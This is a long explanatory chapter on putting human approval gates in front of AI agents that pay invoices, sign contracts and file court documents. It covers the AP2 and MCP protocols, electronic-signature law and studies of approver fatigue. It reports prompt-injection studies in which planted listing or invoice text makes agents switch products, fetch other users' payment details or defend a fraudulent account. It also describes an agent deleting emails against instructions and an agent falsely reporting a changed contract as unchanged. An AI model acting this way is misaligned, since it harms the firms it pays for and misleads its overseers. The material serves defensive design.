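- **Pay only after an approval.** If the clerk closes the window, the client reports "cancel", which is different from a refusal but permits nothing either.

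These rules apply to the client, so they can't stop an agent that operates the whole computer from clicking on the page that opens. The page should therefore move the approval to the clerk's phone. URL mode was introduced in November 2025, and its design may still change, according to the specification.

### AP2 with the buyer present

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers the whole purchase, including the shop's part. Google introduced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It started with card payments, and its roadmap lists bank transfers for later, so it isn't yet a natural choice for paying Harlow Print's invoice. Suppose instead that Harlow Print has an online shop that takes cards, and the clerk asks the agent to order the €8,400 of brochures there.

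AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the user approved this order, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that the user approved paying for it. The user signs both through a "trusted surface", a display that must not use a language model. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the sequence.

1. The agent assembles the order with the shop, which signs the finished checkout.
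2. The agent asks the firm's credential provider, for example a digital wallet, which cards are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates, each containing a digest of the signed checkout, and sends them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface displays them. The clerk approves, and the mandates are signed.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
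6. The agent sends the checkout mandate and the token to the shop. The shop checks that the clerk approved the checkout it signed, and its payment processor charges the card.
7. The shop and the payment side return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same digest, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different order. The agent also never copies a bank account number into the order, so there is no equivalent here of the account ending 9032. An attacker would instead have to run a shop or control the text in one.

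The signature in step 4 can come from the clerk's own key or from a key held by a trusted company that provides the agent. In the second case, the shop relies on that company's statement that the clerk approved, which is weaker evidence than a signature from the clerk's phone. The same company may also build the trusted surface into its own app. That display would meet AP2's rule as long as ordinary code drew it, but an agent controlling the clerk's computer could still interfere with it.

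According to the AP2 specification, when the user is present, an ordinary online checkout in which the shop and the trusted surface communicate directly can often replace the AP2 flow.

### AP2 with the buyer away

AP2 is more useful when nobody will be there to approve the final order. Suppose the clerk says, "Reorder the brochures from Harlow Print if the price drops below €8,000 this month." AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the clerk confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. This echo becomes the basis of a signed authorization.

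The clerk signs "open" mandates, which set the permitted shop, the highest price and an expiry date instead of specifying a finished order. They also include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the price drops, the agent assembles the order and signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key. It sends the open and closed checkout mandates to the shop, and the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. Each recipient runs ordinary code to check that the purchase is within the clerk's limits, and refuses it if it isn't.

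The clerk has therefore approved a range of purchases, much like the standing grant for the weekly flyer. If "brochures" could mean two products at similar prices, the agent chooses between them. AP2 lets the shop bring the user back to confirm when the shop isn't sure it can meet the request, but a shop that stands to gain from a vague order has little reason to ask.

The AP2 specification recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish. It also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until the shop or payment company has rejected the previous one, which is meant to prevent several purchases on one permission. Because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker that might break this rule, the companies receiving the mandates also have to count the purchases made under each permission.

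### What tests of AP2 found

In October 2026 Kodathala and colleagues tested the reference code for version 0.2. The code rejected every attempt they made to change an amount or a payee beyond the signed limits of a mandate. It identifies a shop by a fixed ID, so a misleading name can't redirect the money.

The parts around the signatures were weaker. The sample display shows a name that the shop chooses, while the mandate binds the shop's identifier, so two different shops could look the same to the clerk. A developer should show the identifier, or a name that the firm has checked, next to the name the shop supplies.

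The total budget also works only if the developer who connects the system stores past spending and adds it up. Otherwise orders for €4,800 and €8,400 would both pass under a budget of €9,000. Kodathala and colleagues attributed both gaps to the samples and to the way developers connect them, and found no break in the mandates themselves.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found that AP2's mandates protect a payment's execution but not the reasoning that leads to it, though its evidence was only ten trials of one shopping task on the protocol's first version. Aviv and colleagues analysed version 0.2 and listed 48 threats, rating eight as high risk in at least one type of set-up. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to examine. They also concluded that valid signatures don't show that a purchase matches what the user wanted.

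Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, put misleading text in product listings to test the Gemini models that AP2's sample agents specify by default. The agent looked up another user's payment details in 90% of tests, built a cart that differed from what the user saw in 56%, and switched to a more expensive product in 73.3%. All seventeen Google models they tried were vulnerable to the product switch. One of two models from other companies switched only 1.2% of the time, so training can help, but a buyer can't tell from a model's maker or price whether it is vulnerable.

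AP2's designers expect agents to be fooled and rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves those limits empty, so they block nothing. The only check on the order is then the clerk looking at it on the trusted surface. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent does set permitted shops and a price range.

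Their defence compares each cart with the listing the user saw and ties each lookup of payment details to the session that requested it. It blocked the first two problems without stopping any legitimate purchase. The switch to a more expensive product leaves every signed record consistent, so the defence can only show the user the extra spending and ask. It doesn't need to ask about spending within a budget the user has already stated. A firm that uses AP2 should therefore include a maximum price in every intent record and copy it into the mandate, even when the clerk will be there to approve.

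### The card networks

Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026. It creates a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to do, which the shop and the card's issuer can check. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, the record links the user's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The user has to confirm with a biometric check before the agent can complete a purchase.

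If the user is present, the record confirms that they approved the cart. If they are away, it gives the shop enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation, according to The Paypers. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. Louck and colleagues classify it as proof for a later dispute, not as a way to prevent a bad purchase. The shop can compare a record of the clerk's instruction with the order before the purchase, but somebody has to make that comparison.

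The bank that issued the card can still ask the user to verify the payment. Under AP2, this challenge, for example the 3-D Secure check familiar from online card payments, has to reach the user on a trusted surface such as the banking app. The clerk might therefore approve an order twice, the second time at the request of a company that doesn't depend on the agent's software.

Google and Mastercard handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance in spring 2026 (PYMNTS, *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*). Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing them, and American Express and PayPal are members (DesignRush, *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*). Shared rules across the networks now look more likely than a separate scheme for each, but the details will change. Mandates carry a version number that the recipient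 must match exactly, so a firm's software may stop working with a shop when either side upgrades.

### Comparing the protocols

| Protocol | Who displays the payment | Who signs or vouches for the approval | What the approval covers | When the clerk is away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHEQ | The confirmation server, using details the bank signed | The confirmation server | The operation and its listed details | The payment waits |
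| CIBA with rich authorization requests | The bank's app | The bank's authorization server, by issuing a token | The fields in the request | The request expires |
| Transaction challenge | The authorization server, using the bank's signed challenge | The authorization server, by issuing a token | One transaction, as the challenge describes it | The request expires, unless the bank's rules name another approver |
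| MCP form mode | The agent's client, in the server's words | Nobody | Nothing, unless the server ties the answer to the payment | The call can't continue |
| MCP URL mode | The server's own web page | Whatever the server builds in | Whatever the server builds in | The call can't continue |
| AP2, buyer present | The trusted surface | The clerk's key, or the agent provider's | The shop's signed checkout and the amount | Needs open mandates, signed beforehand |
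| AP2, buyer away | The trusted surface, which shows only the limits | The clerk's key or the agent provider's for the limits, the agent's for the order | Any order within the limits | The agent buys |

A firm can choose how its agent communicates with the firm's own gate, but not which protocol its bank uses. For the Harlow Print transfer, MCP's URL mode is the most practical of these options today. The gate acts as the MCP server, stores the agent's payment call and sends a link. The linked page only directs the clerk to their phone, where the action card appears and the clerk signs the exact payment with a passkey. The gate then submits the order to the bank, which asks for its own approval.

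When the clerk is present for a purchase from a shop, the shop's ordinary checkout page does the same job and leaves the firm less to build, provided the agent can't press the final button. AP2's open mandates are worth the effort when the agent has to buy while nobody is available. The firm should then name the permitted shops, set a low maximum price, and test that a second order fails if it would take spending over the total budget.

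## Confirming contracts, signatures and court filings

A customer who orders from Harlow Print's online shop pays and usually also accepts the shop's terms of sale. A payment protocol can put the payee and the price into signed fields, but the terms may run to ten pages, and whoever approves the order approves all of them.

A contract can be wrong in any sentence, whereas a bank transfer has only a few fields that can be wrong. Contract errors can also take longer to notice. A firm that has paid the wrong account usually finds out when the supplier sends a reminder, but a contract may bind the firm from signature and cause harm only when somebody needs the faulty clause, perhaps a year later. These errors are also harder to undo, because a firm that has given up a right needs the other side's consent or a court order to recover it, while a firm that has overpaid can ask for a known sum back.

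### Which steps to hold

The gate's rules require it to hold any call with legal effect, whatever the sum involved. These calls are hard to recognise because many legal steps look like ordinary messages.

| Step | What the agent's call may look like | What the approver needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | A request to a signing service, or a name at the end of an email | What the document changes, and who may sign it |
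| Accepting terms | A click on "I agree" during a small purchase | Which terms are new |
| Giving notice | An email or a web form | Which contract it ends, and from when |
| Waiving a right | A friendly reply, such as "no need to reprint the damaged boxes" | What the firm can no longer claim |
| Filing | An upload to a court, tax office or public register | What the filer certifies, and the deadline |
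| Settling | An email accepting an offer | Which claims end for good |

An agent that can send email can sign a contract even if the firm never gave it a signing tool. Most US state law on electronic contracts follows the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). Under UETA's official comments, a person who types their name into an emailed purchase order has signed it, and so has a person whose computer automatically sends an order that includes their name.

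A firm can agree with each supplier on one address for notices, amendments and acceptances. The gate then holds only what the agent sends to that address, so the approver doesn't have to review routine emails about proofs and delivery times. UETA allows a recipient to designate an address for a particular kind of message, and a notice sent elsewhere may not count as received. A court might still find a binding promise in an ordinary email, so the contract should also state that only a signed document can change it.

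Under UETA, a message that reaches the designated address counts as received even if nobody has seen it. An agent that sends a cancellation overnight may therefore end a contract before anyone at either firm knows about it.

An agent may ignore an instruction to wait, so the instruction is not a substitute for holding the agent's call until the user approves it. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) recount in *Designing Loyalty* that a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway.

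### Renewing a contract on the same terms

Suppose the firm's two-year printing contract with Harlow Print ends on 31 December 2026. The clerk tells the agent, "Renew the Harlow Print contract on the same terms." Under clause 14.2 of the old contract, either party can end it early with 30 days' notice.

Harlow Print emails a draft in which clause 14.2 requires 180 days' notice. A margin note reads "Notice period updated as agreed with customer." Nobody at the firm agreed to this. A salesperson may have left the note in from another customer's deal, or may have hoped nobody would look. The agent takes the note as fact, reports that the draft renews the contract on the agreed terms, and prepares to sign.

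Without a gate, the firm might discover the change in October 2027, when it finds a cheaper printer and tries to leave. It would have to stay for about six months instead of one. With minimum orders of €3,000 a month, the mistake would cost roughly €15,000.

The agent has to echo back its understanding before it opens the draft. The echo could read: "Renew the printing contract with Harlow Print from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028. Every other term stays as in the contract signed in December 2024. You didn't state the length, so I assumed two years, as before." The agent continues once the clerk agrees.

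1. The gate stores an intent record with the counterparty, a copy of the old contract, the only permitted changes (the dates) and the person who may sign.
2. The agent reads the draft and asks the signing service to sign it. The gate holds the call.
3. The gate fetches the draft from the signing service, not from the agent, and compares it with the old contract.
4. The gate sends a card with the differences to the phone of the firm's director, who has authority to sign contracts. The clerk does not.
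5. If the director approves, the phone signs the document's digest, the same kind of fingerprint that ties an approval to one payment.
6. The gate checks the digest of the file at the signing service again and releases the signature only if the file is unchanged.

For a legal document, the record holds a reference document and a list of permitted changes, rather than the correct values it holds for a payment. A program can then check whether the document has "the same terms".

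### Comparing the draft with the old contract

Ordinary software can make this comparison without understanding either document. A standard method finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Every word outside that series is an addition or a deletion.

Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the first i words of the old contract and the first j words of the draft. If word i of the contract and word j of the draft are the same, then L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1. Otherwise L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1). The program starts from zero, fills in the table and then traces the path back to mark the words that differ. For two contracts of 6,000 words, the table has 36 million entries, which a laptop can handle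 in seconds.

The old clause 14.2 reads "Either party may end this contract early by giving at least 30 days' written notice", which is 15 words. The new clause also has 15 words, and 14 of them match the old clause in order. The number of differing words is 15 + 15 − 2 × 14 = 2, the deleted "30" and the added "180". The program lists both, regardless of the margin note.

A comparison that lists every changed word can still leave out clauses whose meaning has changed. If the draft redefines "written notice" to exclude email, the comparison shows only the new definition, but the change affects every clause that uses the term. Code can search for those clauses and list them under the definition.

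A contract's terms can also change while its text stays the same. If it incorporates "Harlow Print's general terms, as published on its website", those terms may have changed since 2024. A contract that draws on a changing source can still be valid, and the UN trade law commission's model law on automated contracting protects it from challenge on that ground alone (UNCITRAL, 2025). The firm should therefore keep copies of every document its contract refers to and compare those as well.

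The software also has to compare the pages as the signer will see them. If it reads only the text stored in the file, it can miss a clause inserted as an image. A fixed format without editable fields avoids most of these problems, and the gate can reject anything else.

If Harlow Print has moved to a new template, nearly every line will differ and the comparison won't help. The firm can then ask for the old text with new dates. Better still, the firm can write the renewal itself, in one sentence that extends the 2024 contract to 31 December 2028 and leaves all other terms unchanged. The director can read that in full, and the agent has no long draft to misjudge.

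### The card for a contract

For the draft with the longer notice period, the director's card could look like this.

| Line on the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Sign "Printing agreement 2027–2028" with Harlow Print, on behalf of the firm |
| Instruction | "Renew the Harlow Print contract on the same terms" |
| Changes the instruction allows | Start date and end date |
| Other changes | Clause 14.2, notice to end the contract early: "30 days'" becomes "180 days'" |
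| Clauses that depend on a change | Clause 9, minimum orders until the contract ends |
| Compared and unchanged | All other clauses, and Harlow Print's general terms |
| Document | The full text, and the digest of the file at the signing service |

The digest is there for the gate and the signing service. The director reads the list of changes and can open the full text.

If the director refuses, the clerk asks Harlow Print to restore the 30 days. The corrected file has a different digest, so it needs a new approval. Its card shows only the two dates. The director might instead accept the longer notice period in return for a lower price, a decision the agent had no authority to make.

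A first contract with a new supplier has no earlier version to compare it with. The gate can still compare it with the firm's standard terms, but if the supplier insists on its own wording, someone has to read the document, because a card with the parties, value and duration leaves out the other terms.

### When a person can take back a mistake

If the agent had signed the draft without a gate, the firm would probably be bound. Under section 14 of UETA, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code), a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the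 Age of Agentic AI*, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted UETA, while New York has its own law.

The law holds principals to what their representatives sign because they could otherwise keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with a representative (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). Desai and Riedl argue that software doesn't fit the rules for human representatives, because it can't consent to the role and has no fear of penalties. UETA's drafters avoided that difficulty by treating the program as a tool of the person who uses it.

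The best-known exception is section 10(2) of UETA, and the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* shows how closely a state can follow its wording. It covers somebody who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program. If the clerk fills in Harlow Print's automated order form and types 1,000 brochures instead of 100, the clerk can cancel the effect of the order on these conditions:

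- Harlow Print's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On discovering the error, the clerk promptly tells Harlow Print about it and states that the order was unintended.
- The clerk takes reasonable steps to return the brochures, or destroys them if Harlow Print asks.
- The clerk has not used the brochures or benefited from them.

A confirmation screen that repeats the details before the order goes through is enough to remove this right. The drafters wanted sellers to build such screens, which is also why a contract cannot exclude section 10(2). E-SIGN has no equivalent rule.

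Article 14 of UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) gives a similar right in business contracts between parties in different countries. It covers only input errors, such as a wrong keystroke, and lets the person withdraw only the part of the message that contains the error. The article expressly gives the same right to the firm the person was acting for. The parties may agree to exclude the right, which UETA does not allow.

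Neither rule gives the person a right to correct the order and hold the seller to the new version. UNCITRAL considered such a right and rejected it, partly because it would have kept the seller's offer open after the buyer had withdrawn.

### Does this cover the firm's own agent?

These rules usually don't cover a mistake by a firm's own program, as in the renewal, because both require a human to have made the mistake while dealing with somebody else's machine. UETA's drafters class a program's mistake as a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a checking procedure. UNCITRAL likewise confines Article 14 to errors by natural persons.

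In one of Proskauer's examples, an agent receives the order "Buy two boxes of 101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and buys 101 two-packs. Proskauer suggests section 10 may be relevant to misunderstandings like this. The right in section 10(2) doesn't seem to apply, though, because the buyer typed the order correctly and the shop's program did nothing wrong. If the shop displayed a confirmation page, the buyer's agent clicked through it.

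Section 10(1) is more promising because it covers errors by machines as well as people. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting changes or errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error in a message between them if the other would have caught it by following the procedure. UETA counts a callback as such a procedure. The firm and Harlow Print could agree that Harlow Print confirms every order above €5,000 by calling a stored number. If the agent then orders 1,000 brochures instead of 100 and Harlow Print skips the call, the firm has a good argument for cancelling. This wouldn't help with clause 14.2, since Harlow Print's draft arrived unchanged.

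The UN's newer model law deals directly with a party's own system. Under its Article 7, an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Article 8 then limits what the other side can do with an unexpected action. The other party may not rely on it if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
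- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

UNCITRAL explains in the guide that this covers programming errors and third-party interference, and that it can remove a single term from a contract. The firm could therefore keep its renewal and reject only the 180 days.

Both conditions leave room for dispute. Vendors warn that text in a document can mislead an agent, so Harlow Print could argue that a firm using one should expect this to happen. During drafting, UNCITRAL discussed unexpected actions as ones where the user would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. A notice period may not be important enough to meet that description. The second condition depends on who wrote the margin note. A salesperson who invented the agreement knew that the firm hadn't made it. If Harlow Print had sent its new standard terms to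 every customer, it might have had no reason to suspect anything.

A firm can strengthen its position by including a fixed sentence in every renewal request: "We are renewing on the existing terms, and only the dates may change." The gate should send it, so that the agent can't reword it. Harlow Print could then hardly claim it thought the firm expected a longer notice period.

| Rule | Whose mistake it covers | What ends the protection | Can a contract exclude it? |
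|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 10(2) | A person's, with another party's program | An opportunity to correct the error, or a benefit from the goods | No |
| UETA, section 10(1) | A person's or a program's, in messages between the parties | No agreed procedure, or failure to follow it | Yes |
| UN convention, Article 14 | A person's input error, with another party's program | An opportunity to correct the error, or a benefit from the goods | Yes |
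| Model law, Article 8 | The user's own system | The other party had no reason to know | Yes |

Article 8 is optional even within the model law, which has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that a new Commonwealth text aims to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's more recent model laws. It adds that over 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's first model law on electronic commerce, so this one could spread too. For now, most firms would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which varies by country.

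None of these rules would help the firm much if the director had seen "180 days" on the card and approved it, because the firm could no longer call the term unexpected.

### Sole control over a signing key

In the United States, a click can count as an electronic signature. The E-SIGN Act, as published on the legal website OpenJurist, defines an electronic signature as any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record and adopts with the intent to sign. When an agent clicks "I agree", someone has to decide whose intent counts. UETA's drafters found the intent in how people program and use the machine. The law firm Proskauer objects that the developer who programs an agent and the customer who uses it may want different things.

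EU law sets stricter conditions for its stronger signatures. The regulation on electronic identification and signatures, known as eIDAS, distinguishes simple, advanced and qualified signatures. An advanced signature has to meet four requirements:

- It is uniquely linked to the signatory.
- It can identify the signatory.
- The signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use the signing key under their sole control.
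- Its link to the signed data reveals any later change.

A qualified signature is an advanced signature that also uses an approved device and a certificate from a qualified provider. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. The Cloud Signature Consortium's *The EU digital identity wallet* (2024) calls it the "gold standard" because it offers stronger proof of identity and makes it harder for signatories to deny having signed.

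An agent cannot have such a signature of its own, because under the definitions on EUR-Lex a signature certificate links the key to a natural person. If the director gave the agent their key, or the PIN that unlocks it, the agent could sign at any time, and the director would have trouble claiming sole control. The signature might then not count as advanced, and so not as qualified either.

This would not necessarily free the firm from the contract. The signature would still pass the technical checks, and Harlow Print could not tell that a program had made it. The director would have to prove that they had let their key out of their control, which is an awkward defence. Keeping the key away from the agent is safer for both sides.

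A director can have sole control of a signing key that someone else stores. Biometric Update's *New ETSI standard allows for remote signing with identification only* describes services in which a qualified provider generates and protects the key in its own secure device. The user logs in to a separate module, and that login triggers the signature, so the agent must not have access to it. A firm can let its agent upload the final contract to the service and reserve the login for the director's phone. It should also disable any setting that allows one login to release several signatures.

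EU rules published in 2025 and available on EUR-Lex keep the distinction between signatures and seals for services that hold keys remotely. Signatories must have sole control over the use of their keys, with a high level of confidence. Electronic seals, which organisations use instead of personal signatures, require only "control", so a firm could reasonably let a program seal its invoices in bulk. A seal shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't show that a person decided to accept a contract.

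### What a lawyer's signature certifies

A court filing adds a personal promise about the contents. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that evidence supports its factual claims or probably will after further investigation. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. A tap on a phone can prove that the lawyer approved this exact file, but not that they made the inquiry.

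In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawsuit over a hoverboard fire, the injured family's lawyers filed a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One of the lawyers had used his firm's own AI tool to add case law to the draft and had not checked the results. In February 2025 the federal court in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because they had signed the motion without checking the law it cited. The judge held that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to check, even to another lawyer.

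A gate between the agent and the court's filing system could have flagged the eight cases in seconds by looking up each citation in a case-law database. For an AI-drafted filing, the lawyer's card should show:

- the court, the case number and the deadline;
- what the document asks the court to do;
- each cited case, with a link if the database has it and a warning if it doesn't;
- each quotation that doesn't match the text of the case;
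- each factual claim without a reference to the evidence.

Checking that a case exists is easier than checking that it supports the draft. A real case may hold the opposite of what the draft claims, and comparing quotations won't catch this if the draft only paraphrases. The lawyer has to read the relevant passages. The gate can block filing until the lawyer has opened each link, but that doesn't show the lawyer read the passages.

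The password for the court's filing system needs the same protection as a signing key. In US federal courts, a filing counts as signed by a lawyer if it is made through the lawyer's account with their authorisation and has their name in the signature block. A lawyer who gives an agent the password and general permission to file may therefore be signing everything it uploads.

Under Rule 11, an opponent must give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document before seeking sanctions. A judge who notices the problem first doesn't have to wait.

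The approver is sometimes the client rather than the lawyer. The professional rules that most US states follow leave the decision to settle to the client, so an agent at a law firm needs the client's approval before it accepts an offer of €5,000. The card should go to the client's phone and state which claims the payment would end, since "full and final settlement" may cover more than the dispute at hand.

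Holding a legal step can also cause harm. A payment held over a weekend may cost a little interest, but an appeal held too long may be lost for good, and a late notice can extend a contract for a year. The gate should know the deadline for each filing and notice, warn the approver several working days ahead, and pass the card to a named substitute with the same authority if nobody responds. Even when a deadline is close, the gate should never file without approval, because an attacker could otherwise get a document past the lawyer by having the agent submit it at the last minute.

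## Keeping approvers attentive and testing whether they catch errors

A clerk, director or lawyer can approve a card without reading it, and the signature will be just as valid. Researchers have measured how often people let errors through, first in online banking and more recently with AI agents. The results vary so widely that a firm can't rely on a rate from a study and has to test its own approvers.

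### What people miss

Online-banking customers who confirm each transfer through a second channel have much the same job as the clerk. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied such customers in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). Participants played customers of a simulated bank that texted them a code, according to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*. The text message also gave the destination account, which the researchers sometimes altered. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21% of the altered transfers went through when half the digits were different, and 61% when only one digit in eight was.

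A customer also has to check the account number against the right source. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online-banking customers to pay two invoices using their own bank's confirmation method. In the second transfer, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and showed the false number on the confirmation page too. Most participants did not check their transfers at all, and many compared the details with the false page instead of the invoice. With Harlow Print, even the invoice would have been the wrong source, because it contained the false account number.

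An AI agent's error is often an action that nobody requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved 40% of the unrequested actions. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But about a third approved a $25 lounge pass, and a similar share approved $12 of travel insurance.

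The largest test involved Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk handling the firm's money. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

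| Study | Who decided | What was wrong | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlZomai and colleagues | People playing bank customers | Half the digits of the account | 21% |
| AlZomai and colleagues | People playing bank customers | One digit in eight | 61% |
| Yan | 34 people who decided on every action | An action nobody had requested | 40% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | A clearly dangerous command | 86% |

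Differences between the tasks explain part of the spread. The bank's customers had a short number to compare, in a message sent for that purpose. The testers had to interpret a command in the middle of other work. An action card for a payment is closer to the bank's message, but a card for a contract may be closer to the command.

### How attention wears off

Approval fatigue is hard to detect from a log, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were fine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. If 3% of the requests were bad, a perfect approver would also have accepted 97%.

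The planted command is better evidence. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some testers who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Plans come up less often and give people more to disagree with, but people may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because they found an error.

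People also turn prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval; the alternative, according to the paper, was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

A system shouldn't stop requiring approval just because someone has approved twenty requests in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

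Cutting the number of prompts does not by itself make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the second group saw only actions they had set to "ask", and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later.

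The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. Participants felt equally in control whether they decided on every action, set rules or left some decisions to a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through can create an "illusion of oversight", and these ratings suggest that approvers may not notice the illusion.

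The clerk gets about four prompts a day, far fewer than the 50 after which the testers did worst. But a clerk who leaves the cards until the last working day of the month has 87 to review in one sitting. The gate can present cards as they arrive and enforce a break after ten in a row. It should also save its longest cards for risky payments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants rated the workload of the short description at 27 out of 100 on average, and that of the fullest display at 43.

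### Limits on repeated requests

An agent that has gone wrong can keep asking until somebody says yes. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with an approver who reads the approval card but sometimes overlooks a difference. The attack succeeded every time without limits on requests. It still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with their gate's limits on, even though the card was accurate and each approval covered only one exact action.

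If an approver lets each bad card through with probability q, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of n bad cards gets through is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 20%, that is 49% after three cards and 89% after ten. For q = 5%, it is 14% after three and 40% after ten. A firm needs a limit to reduce n, and better cards or more attentive approvers to reduce q.

Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven agent frameworks for flooding. None of them limits it within a run, so a firm will probably have to build the limits into its gate.

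- **Cap the number of cards.** The researchers' gate allows one pending card per session and three per user, and accepts six calls a minute from each session. The firm could also cap each agent at 12 cards a day, three times the normal number. If an agent reaches the cap, the gate should alert a colleague, because the cap will also delay real payments.
- **Merge duplicates.** Identical requests should produce one card. For payments, the gate can go further and group requests by destination account, so that a request for €8,390 doesn't get a fresh card after the clerk has refused €8,400.
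- **Lock the agent out after refusals.** The researchers' gate does this after three. The lock should last until somebody has found out why the agent kept asking. If it reset every morning, the agent would get 63 attempts in a month with 21 working days, and an approver who misses 5% of bad cards would almost certainly approve one of them.
- **Apply the refusal to the outcome.** *Let the Agent Do It?* asks what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If the clerk refuses a payment to 9032, the gate should block that account for every tool and every agent until a person lifts the block.

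A waiting period gives people time to correct a bad approval. The gate could hold an approved payment to a new or changed account until noon on the next working day and notify a colleague in the meantime. Most invoices allow at least two weeks for payment, so a day's delay would rarely matter for the 26 such payments a month. The wait helps only if somebody checks the payment during it, for example by calling Harlow Print. The agent must have no way to shorten the wait.

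A second approver helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of bad cards independently, both miss 4%. If they read the same card in the same way, both may miss close to 20%. The firm can reduce this overlap by having them check different things. The clerk confirms that the firm owes the money, and a colleague who hasn't seen the clerk's decision confirms the account with the supplier. None of these experiments tested a waiting period or a second person, so the case for both rests on this reasoning.

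### When the agent argues for the payment

An agent that has accepted 9032 as Harlow Print's new account can also persuade the clerk to approve it. The clerk sees the gate's warning and asks the agent about it, and the agent replies that Harlow Print changed banks this month and that the invoice confirms it. The whole reply comes from the attacker's line in the PDF. Injected text can mislead the user this way even when the agent has no payment tool, as when text in a two-cent transfer made a bank's assistant send a customer a phishing message.

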